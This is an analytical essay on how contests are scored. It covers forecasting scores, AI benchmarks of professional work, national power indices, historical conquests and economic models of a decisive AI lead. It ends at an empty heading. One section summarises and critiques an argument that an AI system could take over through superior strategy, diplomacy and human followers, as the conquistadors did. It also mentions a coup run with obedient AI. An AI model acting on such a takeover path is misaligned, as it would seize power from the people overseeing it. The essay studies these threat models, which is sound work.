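Suppose a market prices 90 questions fairly and misprices ten others by 20 percentage points each. One forecaster copies the market's price every time. Another gives the true chance on the ten mispriced questions but is off by ten percentage points on each of the other 90. The average squared distance from the true chance is 0.004 for the copier and 0.009 for the other forecaster, so the copier will tend to have the better Brier score. But the copier sees no reason to bet. The other forecaster can buy one contract on each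 mispriced question and gain an average of 20 cents on each, or $2 in total. Bets on the 90 fairly priced questions break even on average.

The forecaster with the worse accuracy score therefore makes more money. Trading fees could easily change this. At two cents per contract, betting on all 100 questions would cost $2 and use up the whole profit. The forecaster would then have to know which of their disagreements with the market were worth betting on, and the Brier score doesn't measure that directly.

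### Beating a professional and finishing the job

The choice of score can also greatly change how capable AI systems appear on tests of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

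The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month later, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Developers have since released much stronger models, so neither figure describes what AI can do now.

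The scoring explains only part of this difference. The freelance projects were also typically longer, and many required video, animation or three-dimensional models, which AI agents of the time handled badly. But even on identical tasks, the share of comparisons a model wins could differ greatly from the share of its work that a client would accept, because one piece of work can be better than another even when both are unusable.

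A long project, like the ten-step plan described earlier, also gives a model more chances to fail. A model that does each of ten parts acceptably 80% of the time, with independent failures, will do all ten acceptably in about 11% of projects, even if it beats a professional on most of the parts.

Whether the work is worth buying also depends on the cost of checking it. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, the AI costs almost nothing, and checking its work costs the client $40. If the work isn't acceptable, the client hires the freelancer after all. The expected cost of trying the AI first is

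$40 + (1 − acceptance rate) × $200.

The average cost per task is $140 if the client can accept half of the AI's work, and $220 if they can accept only a tenth. Trying the AI first saves money when the acceptance rate is above 20%. If checking takes an expert several hours and costs $150, the rate has to be above 75%.

A low win rate can also understate what a model could earn. Translations that lose to a professional's nine times out of ten may still sell well at a hundredth of the price to people who only want the gist of a letter. They would score poorly in GDPval's comparisons, although these customers might never have hired a professional.

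### Few games, weak opponents and shared luck

Most of these experiments are small because they are expensive to run, and a handful of games is weak evidence of which system is better. If the three models in the September vending contest had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that one of them would win at least three of the four games. GPT-6 Sol's lead is more convincing because it also had the best solo results of the three, by almost $4,000.

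Thirty games give better evidence about the winner than about the losers. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026), eleven language models fought in a simple video game until one was left. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games (43%), far more than the 9% expected if all the models were equally good. Three models never won, but only 17 wins were left for the ten models other than Grok. Even if those ten had been equally good, each would have had a 17% chance of winning none, so we would expect one or two models without a win.

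Forecasting contests with few questions have the same problem. Lu cites a calculation for a 50-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster competes with one whose forecasts contain a moderate amount of random error. The worse forecaster wins 24% of the time.

Adding weak opponents to a contest can raise a model's win rate without making it any better at the work, and playing more games would not correct this. Grok 4.3 finished Vending-Bench 2 with an average of only $35, having lost most of its $500 starting money. A model that reliably ended the year with $600 would beat it nearly every time but make a profit of only $100.

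Luck that affects all competitors at once affects rank and money differently. If ten AI traders all buy shares during a rising market, all ten may make money, but their profits are not ten independent pieces of evidence that AI can trade. Comparing the traders removes the gain they share, but not all of the luck, because a trader who borrowed to buy more shares will come first in a rising market and last in a falling one. The fifteen real businesses all operated in the same few days before Christmas, and all twelve sales came through Google's advertisements. A better week for advertising might have raised Fable's sales enough to put it ahead of Astra, which had hardly advertised.

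## Wars and conquests scored both ways

Countries fight too rarely, and under too many different conditions, for anyone to rate them like chess players. Political scientists instead try to predict the winner of a conflict from the resources each side has at the start. Many use *gross* indicators, which add up a country's resources. One is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Another is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending.

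In *The Power of Nations*, an article from 2018, the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that gross indicators make large, poor countries look too strong, because their people use up most of what they produce. Beckley prefers *net* resources:

net resources = gross resources − costs of production, welfare and security.

Suppose one country has 100 million people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 10 million who each produce $15,000. The first has the larger output, $200 billion against $150 billion. But if it costs $1,500 a year to feed, house and police each person, the first country has $50 billion left over and the second has $135 billion.

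Reardon (2019), in *Article Review 122*, a review of Beckley's article, notes that nobody has the data to draw up such accounts for many countries over long periods. Beckley therefore uses a rough substitute:

power = GDP × GDP per person.

In the example, this formula also favours the second country by 5.6 to 1, but that country's net resources are only 2.7 times as large as the first's. The formula can rank two countries correctly and still give a very inaccurate measure of the gap between them.

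Beckley tested the indicators on a dataset of militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The side with the higher GDP won 64% of the time, as did the side with the higher CINC score. The side that scored higher on Beckley's formula won 70%. Since a coin toss would pick the winner half the time, the formula is a real improvement on GDP and CINC, but Reardon thinks the improvement is too small to support Beckley's claim that gross indicators are unsound.

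*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) is more critical of the usual way of comparing two sides' capabilities, finding that it predicts the outcomes of disputes barely better than random guessing. The two results may be compatible, because most militarised disputes end without a winner, and an indicator that helps to pick the winner may be little use for predicting whether there will be one. Carroll and Kenkel also trained a machine-learning model on the same underlying data, and it did about ten times better than the standard measure, so part of the problem is how the standard measure combines the data.

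None of these percentages measures the win probability of the more intelligent side, because a country with a high GDP per person usually has better weapons, roads and courts as well as better schools. They also leave out payoff, since a dispute over a few fishing boats counts as much as one over a province.

### China's large economy

Nineteenth-century China is the best case for net indicators. China outranked Britain in GDP and CINC, but Britain defeated it in the First Opium War (1839–1842) and the Second (1856–1860). The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's economy in 1870 was about half the size of China's but produced about six times as much per person. Multiplying the two ratios gives Britain about three times China's power, the figure Beckley reports.

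Britain's payoff from the First Opium War was less impressive than its victory. It received Hong Kong, the right to trade at five ports and 21 million silver dollars, which was about 1% of Britain's annual output. The trade was worth more in the long run, but some of it would have taken place without the war. Britain did not gain control of China's economy, then the world's largest, and the Chinese emperor went on taxing and governing nearly everyone he had governed before.

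### Objections to the formula

Reardon suspects that net indicators do better than gross ones mainly for countries that are both populous and poor, because disputes involving China and Russia make up a large share of the cases where net indicators do better. If so, gross indicators may be good enough for other countries.

In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on the same theme, Layne summarises an objection by the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson. The Soviet Union competed with the United States as a superpower for over forty years, although its GDP was never more than 40% of America's. With that GDP and a slightly larger population, it had at most about a seventh of American power by Beckley's formula. A country may need only enough resources to pass some threshold, such as the cost of a large nuclear arsenal, and the formula has no threshold. In the same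 discussion, Emma Ashford points out that the formula also omits security costs and people's skills, although Beckley considers both important.

Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, disputes that a high income per person makes a country stronger. It argues that low incomes make soldiers and weapons cheaper, and that China's low average income hid a prosperous middle class of about 250 million people when the post appeared, nearly as many as the whole American population. The formula, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, can give odd results for unequal countries. If the poorest half of a population produced 10% of the output and then disappeared, GDP would fall by 10%, but the country's measured power would rise by 62% (0.9² / 0.5 = 1.62).

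Beckley's formula in effect squares GDP, so it magnifies errors in GDP. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, describes how Nigeria's statisticians revised their methods in 2014 and raised their estimate of the country's GDP by 89%. Under Beckley's formula, that revision would have made Nigeria 3.6 times as powerful.

Kitchen objects to any single score for national power because a resource that helps in one kind of conflict may be useless in another. Analysts should first work out what gives a country an advantage in the case they are studying, including whether its rank matters or the size of the gap between it and its rivals. Still, one rough score can be better than another. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* prefers net resources to CINC. CINC showed China drawing level with the United States more than a decade before the essay appeared, yet China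 still could not keep the American navy out of disputed parts of the South China Sea.

### Two Spanish conquests

Neither gross nor net resources would have predicted the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led private expeditions. Both received reinforcements, but Spain never committed more than a small part of its strength. The population and land figures here are rough estimates.

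| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Pizarro in Peru, 1532–1533 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish force at the start | About 500 soldiers and 16 horses | 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback |
| Opponent | Aztec Empire, about 5 million people | Inca Empire, about 10 million people |
| Main local help | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | Losers of a recent Inca civil war, and peoples the Incas had conquered |
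| Smallpox | Broke out during the war | Probably killed the emperor before Pizarro came, which led to the civil war |
| Land gained | About 200,000 square kilometres | About 2 million square kilometres, though some Incas held out until 1572 |

Cortés came close to losing. The governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest him, and he had to leave the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, to fight it. He won, and most of the defeated soldiers joined him. Soon afterwards the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. Cortés returned the next year with about 900 Spaniards, tens of thousands of local allies and a fleet of small warships for the surrounding lake. The allies made up roughly 98% of the army. The city fell after a siege of almost three months.

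Pizarro's decisive success took one afternoon. The Inca emperor Atahualpa came to a meeting at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and left his army outside the town. The Spaniards ambushed the attendants and seized Atahualpa. For the next eight months the empire's officials obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner, including one to collect a huge ransom for Pizarro.

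Cortés and Pizarro each beat an empire, but the payoff depended greatly on who received it. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, recalled that a horseman's share of the gold from Tenochtitlan came to about 80 pesos, when a horse cost several hundred. A horseman who fought under Pizarro at Cajamarca received about 8,900 pesos of gold, as well as silver. The Spanish crown gained subjects and, later, enormous silver mines. The people of central Mexico lost far more than the soldiers won, since their numbers fell by perhaps 90% over the following century.

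### Can a small advantage conquer an empire?

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a modest advantage can be enough to take over a much larger society. He is responding to a simple model of military takeover that came up in conversations about AI, in which conquering the world takes more power than the rest of the world combined. Cortés started with one soldier for every 10,000 people in the Aztec Empire.

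Kokotajlo accepts that Spanish technology mattered but doubts that it was enough. Armoured men could still die, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use all his equipment and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He thinks they would have lacked the Spaniards' skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards judged well whom they could recruit, when they could break a promise and what the local rulers would tolerate, while those rulers often misjudged them.

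Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' skill at strategy and diplomacy to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had also taken an emperor prisoner. The historian Matthew Restall describes seizing a ruler and recruiting local allies as routine Spanish methods, and he ranks disease, divisions among local peoples, and steel weapons among the main causes of the conquests. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might take over without weapons far more advanced than people have, if its advantage in strategy and diplomacy were as large as the conquistadors' was. It could work through human followers, much as Cortés worked through his Tlaxcalan allies.

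The most common objection is that the Spaniards won mainly because of disease. Smallpox and other European diseases killed vast numbers of people in the Americas, while many Spaniards were immune. Kokotajlo replies that losing 90% of the population would reduce an empire's strength by about 90%, so odds of 10,000 to 1 against the Spaniards would still be 1,000 to 1. His critics answer that a society with so many dead can't keep its armies, harvests and chain of command going. If its effective strength fell by 99.9%, the odds would be only 10 to 1.

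The timing supports Kokotajlo on this point. Most of the deaths in Mexico came after the conquest, and the first epidemic killed an estimated quarter to half of the population, roughly. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, so it weakened both sides. In Peru, however, its main effect may have been to start a civil war, which death counts don't measure.

Other conquests did not depend on disease. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against opponents who had guns and had long lived with the same diseases. But his advantage lay partly in ships built for the Atlantic, and he held ports rather than large territories. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company persuaded Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of Bengal, to change sides before the Battle of Plassey. The company gained £2.5 million from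 its victory and Clive £234,000, and eight years later the company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Another objection is that the technological gap in the Americas was enormous. Armies in Europe and Asia had used iron weapons and cavalry for more than two thousand years, and had slowly learned how foot soldiers could stop a charge. The Aztecs and Incas had neither iron nor horses, and small groups of Spanish horsemen could scatter thousands of men. Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo recorded forecasts in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He expected to rank steel armour first in importance, then horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave himself only a 20% chance of getting the whole order right. The reading did not change his overall view.

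Later fighting suggests that part of the Spanish advantage was temporary. Inca forces did better in open battle once they knew what horses could do, and the Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and kept their independence for about three centuries. Kokotajlo can count this as evidence for the value of experience, but his inference about AI assumes that being much more intelligent would make up for never having conquered anything before.

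Much of the evidence for Spanish cunning also comes from the Spaniards. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner describes how their letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike. Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and was writing to the king to justify himself, so he had good reason to make his success look planned. The rulers of Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades and may have thought they were using Cortés.

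### Hannibal's victories

Hannibal, a Carthaginian general, invaded Italy in 218 BC. He crossed the Alps with about 26,000 men, gathered more in northern Italy and destroyed three Roman armies in under two years. At Cannae in 216 BC, the last of these victories, his army surrounded a larger one and killed about 50,000 men while losing about 6,000. But Carthage lost the war. Under the peace of 201 BC, it gave up Spain and all but ten of its warships, and had to pay Rome 10,000 talents of silver over fifty years.

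Hannibal could have had a large advantage over Rome in every battle and still run out of soldiers first, because he had far fewer of them. The Greek historian Polybius reports that Rome and its Italian allies had about 770,000 men fit to fight a few years before Hannibal invaded. Hannibal had about 50,000 at Cannae, where he killed about eight Romans for every man he lost. If he had kept fighting at that ratio, he would have run out of soldiers after killing about 400,000 men, and Rome and its allies would still have had more than 350,000.

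Hannibal understood this and tried to win over Rome's allies. By Polybius's figures, only about 270,000 of the 770,000 men were Roman citizens (including the Campanians, who lived around Capua). Without its allies, Rome would have run out of men first at the same rate of losses. After Cannae, Capua and much of southern Italy joined Hannibal, but most of central Italy stayed loyal to Rome. The historian Michael Fronda argues that local rivalries held Hannibal back, because when one city joined him, its nearby enemies had a reason to stay with Rome.

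Hannibal destroyed Roman armies in battle, but his victories didn't give him control of the means by which Rome raised new ones. Pizarro took over a working government by capturing one man, Atahualpa. Hannibal could not do the same in Rome, where the consuls who commanded the armies served for a year, and when two of them died in battle the Romans elected others. Cortés formed an army from the Aztecs' enemies and many of their subjects. Hannibal also gained allies, but he had to use some of his strength to defend the cities that joined him. The Romans mostly avoided fighting him in the open, retook the cities one at a time and eventually invaded Africa, where they defeated him at Zama in 202 BC.

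Avoiding battle has helped many weaker sides since. The American Interest's *what is power* (2009) cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with the larger population and military strength won 71% of the time. When the weaker side answered conventional forces with an unconventional strategy, usually guerrilla warfare, it won almost 64% of the time. Such wars must have been a minority of the 196, because the weaker side won only 29% overall. Weaker sides choose guerrilla warfare where they have mountains, popular support or a patient enemy, so the strategy may explain only part of their success.

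Kitchen recounts that American officials in Vietnam measured their progress by counting enemy dead and comparing losses. By those measures, Hannibal was winning his war against Rome in 216 BC, but he eventually lost it.

### Expeditions that failed

Famous cases are a poor sample for estimating anyone's chance of success. People remember Cortés because he won, and Hannibal because it is surprising to win so many battles and still lose the war. A general who wins three great battles and then the war, as expected, is a less interesting example.

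The Spanish expeditions that failed are much less well known. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 settlers to the Atlantic coast of North America in 1526, and about 150 came back. Hernando de Soto's expedition explored the American South from 1539 to 1543 with more than 600 men. De Soto and about half of his men died, and the expedition established no settlements.

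De Soto's failure is especially useful because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In North America he had similar weapons, more experience and over three times as many men as Pizarro started with. But he found many smaller chiefdoms instead of an empire whose ruler he could seize. His intelligence had presumably not changed much in seven years, so the different results must owe a lot to the opponents, the terrain and luck.

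Leaving out the failures can make luck look like ability. If 100 expeditions set out and each has an independent 5% chance of conquering an empire, there is an 88% chance that at least three will succeed. A reader who hears only about the successes may conclude that their leaders had rare ability.

Kokotajlo answers that he did not pick his cases from a long list of attempts on similar targets. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell to small Spanish forces within about fifteen years. The conquistadors' success rate is two out of two if only attempts on these empires are counted, but much lower if every expedition is included.

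The two counts serve different purposes. Someone planning an expedition needs to know how often expeditions succeed, while an empire's ruler needs to know how likely the empire is to survive all the expeditions that may come. If each expedition has a 5% chance of success and twenty come, one after another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

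## Whether economic growth alone could give decisive advantage

A country could also come to dominate the world by growing its economy faster than everyone else. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson says he thinks the country that leads in AI probably could, but only if it worked hard to keep its technology from rivals. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries, some with nuclear weapons, would use force to stop it.

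### Growth that speeds up

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do almost all mental and physical work. At present, a country can build factories much faster than it can raise and train workers. If AI and robots could do the work instead, the country could use extra output to build more of them, which would increase output again. Some of them would do research, and the resulting better technology would speed up growth further. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to raise growth rates much.

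Davidson illustrates the idea with a formula for output after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Y₀ is a country's initial output. The country's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.01, and the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
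|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would still be 2 after 49 years.

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so real growth would have to slow before then. Davidson's argument requires growth to become very fast first, with output doubling every couple of years. He thinks the most advanced technology might allow an economy to double in weeks.

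The follower reaches an output of 2 in year 50, so it always stays 50 years behind the leader, but those 50 years contain more and more growth. The same thing happens with a smaller lead. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both are growing at 3% a year, it is about 14 years ahead. If output in both later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor of 128 in output.

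### Half of world output

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone. Davidson argues that when countries trade, their growth rate depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the others would start with three times its output and grow faster. With starting outputs of 1 and 3 and the same k, the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% in 30 years.

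A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead. This would also give it a strong bargaining position, because it could turn down any deal that threatened its lead.

No country produces half of the world's output today, so the leader would first have to raise its share. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 70% of the world total. But Britain's rise, from about 1% to 8%, took from 1500 to 1900. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain had already reached about 3% in 1700, before it industrialised. After 1700, the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's roughly tripled. The same increase would bring the United States to about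 half of world output, which might not be enough.

Allies could also pass the threshold together. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia produce just over half of world output at market exchange rates, but less than 40% at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries. Market exchange rates are the better measure if growth depends mostly on machines that countries buy from one another, and purchasing-power parity is better if growth depends on local labour and materials.

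Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, because no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would keep that share and still outgrow the rest, but later. But the losses might be unequal. If the leader's output fell to a quarter and everyone else's fell to a half, its share would drop from 60% to 43%, and the others would outgrow it. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, and that a country might accept somewhat slower growth for a short time in return for lasting dominance.

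### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology spreads to rivals. Copying something is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan, South Korea and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can take apart a robot or a chip, hire people who know how it works, or train their own AI on the leader's output. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a published graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar models much easier to build.

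In the formula, a leader with twice the follower's output grows twice as fast. To keep the ratio at 2, copying would have to add half the leader's growth rate to the follower's. That is one percentage point a year when the leader grows at 2%, and 25 points when it grows at 50%. Copying can therefore keep the ratio from rising only if it speeds up as growth does.

Davidson expects a lot of diffusion unless a government prevents it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by, say, showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several AI companies compete for the business, the Germans may keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

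To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. Current policy instead favors technology exports, which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists among the means of achieving American dominance. Davidson sees two likelier routes. One is a coup by a small group that uses obedient AI systems to run the government and economy. The other is an alliance that shares its technology internally and withholds it from authoritarian countries, as existing controls on chip exports do to some extent.

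Kokotajlo (2019) is more doubtful that rivals could keep up. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. He estimated that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910, which would mean odds of about 10 to 1 in Germany's favor. He reasoned that if progress became ten times as fast, a lead of three years might be enough. Britain had failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but a single AI project should leak less than a whole economy. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

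Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten a year, so they are three years behind. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of only about four months. To keep a three-year lead, it would need 300 secret ideas.

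He compares two cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds, like the constant 50 years in Davidson's formula. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. A project that produces only a tenth of its own progress will therefore find it very hard to keep its lead, measured in time.

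When Davidson's essay appeared in 2025, Kokotajlo returned to the question of leaks. He argued that people copy at human speed, so if one country's AI systems made progress a hundred times as fast as usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how to make a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that those engineers would have their own AI, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if their AI were about as good as the leader's, but he expected it to be far behind at the time that mattered.

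This later argument avoids the earlier mistake only if the leader makes most of the progress itself, so that the progress mainly benefits the leader, and turns better AI into factories and robots before the others catch up. Davidson thinks a six-month lead could be very large while AI is improving itself, but that followers might have years to catch up afterwards if building the physical economy takes that long.

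### Breaking up the winning side

An alliance that outgrew everyone else might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer not to form the first alliance.

He replies that some people take such risks anyway, as coup plotters do, and that members might use AI to make promises they could not break. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite the winners against outsiders without giving any of them a reason to leave. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

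A government would do this through laws and, ultimately, force. But if force can keep the winning side together, other countries could also use it to prevent that side from winning. The reply works within a country but doesn't settle what happens between countries, the question Davidson set aside at the start.

### Claiming resources in space

A country might also gain by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might produce vastly more than all others. Davidson doesn't know whether a small lead would be enough to take nearly everything. If a country with 60% of world output collected 60% of the new energy, its share would stay at 60%. But if the first to arrive could claim the best places and keep others out, that country might get more than 90% of the energy.

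Even dividing the solar system in proportion to output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose that output in the earlier example cannot rise above 100 on Earth. The leader reaches that limit in year 49 and the follower reaches it 50 years later, so they end up equal. But if they divide the solar system in year 49 in proportion to their output, the leader gets 98% of it, and the follower can't catch up by copying technology.

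Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has the only advanced AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling unlikely, because he expected doubling to take about a year soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He later decided that the company might already have much more capable AI by the start of the nine months, which made faster doubling more plausible.

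### RAND's model of a widening lead

In a second model, a leader can gain a decisive advantage without having half of world output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines when a head start in AI fades and when it reinforces itself. It defines a leader as having a *decisive economic advantage* when its lead keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

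The model has two sides, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how productive each side's AI and other methods are.
- **Deployment:** how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- **Hardware:** how many chips, data centres and power plants each side has for running AI.
- **Capital:** how much other equipment each side has per person.

Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means that they are equal. While hardware is plentiful,

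income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap).

If better technology doubles the leader's productivity and wider use of AI doubles it again, the leader's income per person is at first about 2.6 times the follower's (4^0.7). Once the leader has built enough equipment to match its higher productivity, its income per person is four times the follower's.

The gaps also affect one another. After the head start has ended, they change each year as follows:

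change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap.

Here β measures how much AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. When λx and λz are negative, they measure how fast the gaps close through copying and other forms of catching up. In that case, the lead widens if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

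Suppose that λx and λz are both −0.2, and that the leader starts with equal gaps in technology and deployment and twice the follower's income. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 product of λx and λz, so the lead fades. If capital adjusts at once, the income ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1 after seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead widens. The logarithm of the income ratio then doubles about every seven years, taking the ratio from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256.

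Sytsma also allows λx to be positive, which means a lead in AI directly helps the leader build better AI. The right-hand side of the condition is then negative, so the lead widens no matter how little the leader learns from deployment.

Scarce hardware changes the condition. The leader can deploy only as much AI as it can run, but it can spend its higher income on more hardware. If μ measures how strongly income raises the hardware gap, λh measures how quickly that gap closes, and other capital adjusts quickly, the lead widens when

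β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

With β at 0.9 and both λx and λh at −0.2, the lead widens if μ is 0.1 and fades if μ is 0.01. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a leader that invests heavily, even though it limits how much AI the leader can use.

These equations assume that the follower closes a constant proportion of each gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a lead that would otherwise widen without limit could settle at some very large size.

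### How often the lead becomes decisive

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing values for most of these quantities at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

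| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead widens but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the middle group, leaders were on average only about 30% richer than followers after 20 years, although Sytsma counts all of these runs as decisive economic advantages because the lead was still widening.

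Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, so AI progress reinforced itself. In another 80, the main cause was the leader's reinvestment in hardware, and in the remaining two it was learning from deployment. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter summary under the same title, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

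The shares in the table depend on ranges that Sytsma had to assume, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma treated every value of λx between −0.3 and 0.5 as equally likely, so about five runs in eight had self-reinforcing progress from the outset. To set the upper limit of 0.5, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software improve four times as fast, that half of this would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed would stay with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1.

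About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of those (1,942) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% (82) did. Someone who gives self-reinforcing progress only a 10% chance, but accepts everything else in the model, should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of half the time.

The other ranges also affect the result. Sytsma had no historical evidence for β or ρ and let each vary from 0 to 1. At the midpoints, their product is 0.25, while the forces that close the gaps multiply to at most 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11. A typical choice of values therefore gives a widening lead when hardware is plentiful, even if AI progress doesn't reinforce itself.

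The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and will stay under its owners' control, and it leaves out third countries, alliances and wars. Third countries could matter a great deal, because in Davidson's argument a leader with less than half of world output loses if the others trade with one another.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could avoid a 100-fold gap by acting late. For the runs that ended in such a gap, Sytsma went back to the moment when the gap first reached fivefold and changed the model's values from then on. A policy of "full-stack denial" slowed the leader's AI progress and made it harder for the leader to obtain hardware and learn from deployment. "Ecosystem containment" limited how widely other countries adopted the leader's AI.

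| Response at a fivefold gap | Avoids a 100-fold gap when AI progress reinforces itself | Avoids it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped, and strong denial worked in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases when it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. But strength made a large difference in the other cases, where tripling the size of the policy raised its success rate from 30% to 93% even at a fivefold gap. Those percentages come from only about 80 runs.

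The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing progress largely because of how Sytsma defined them. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx could be as high as 0.5, so in most of these runs AI progress kept reinforcing itself after the follower acted. Nobody knows how much a real policy could lower λx. A follower that could sabotage the leader's research, or catch up by stealing its models, might do much better.

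### Gains that leave shares unchanged

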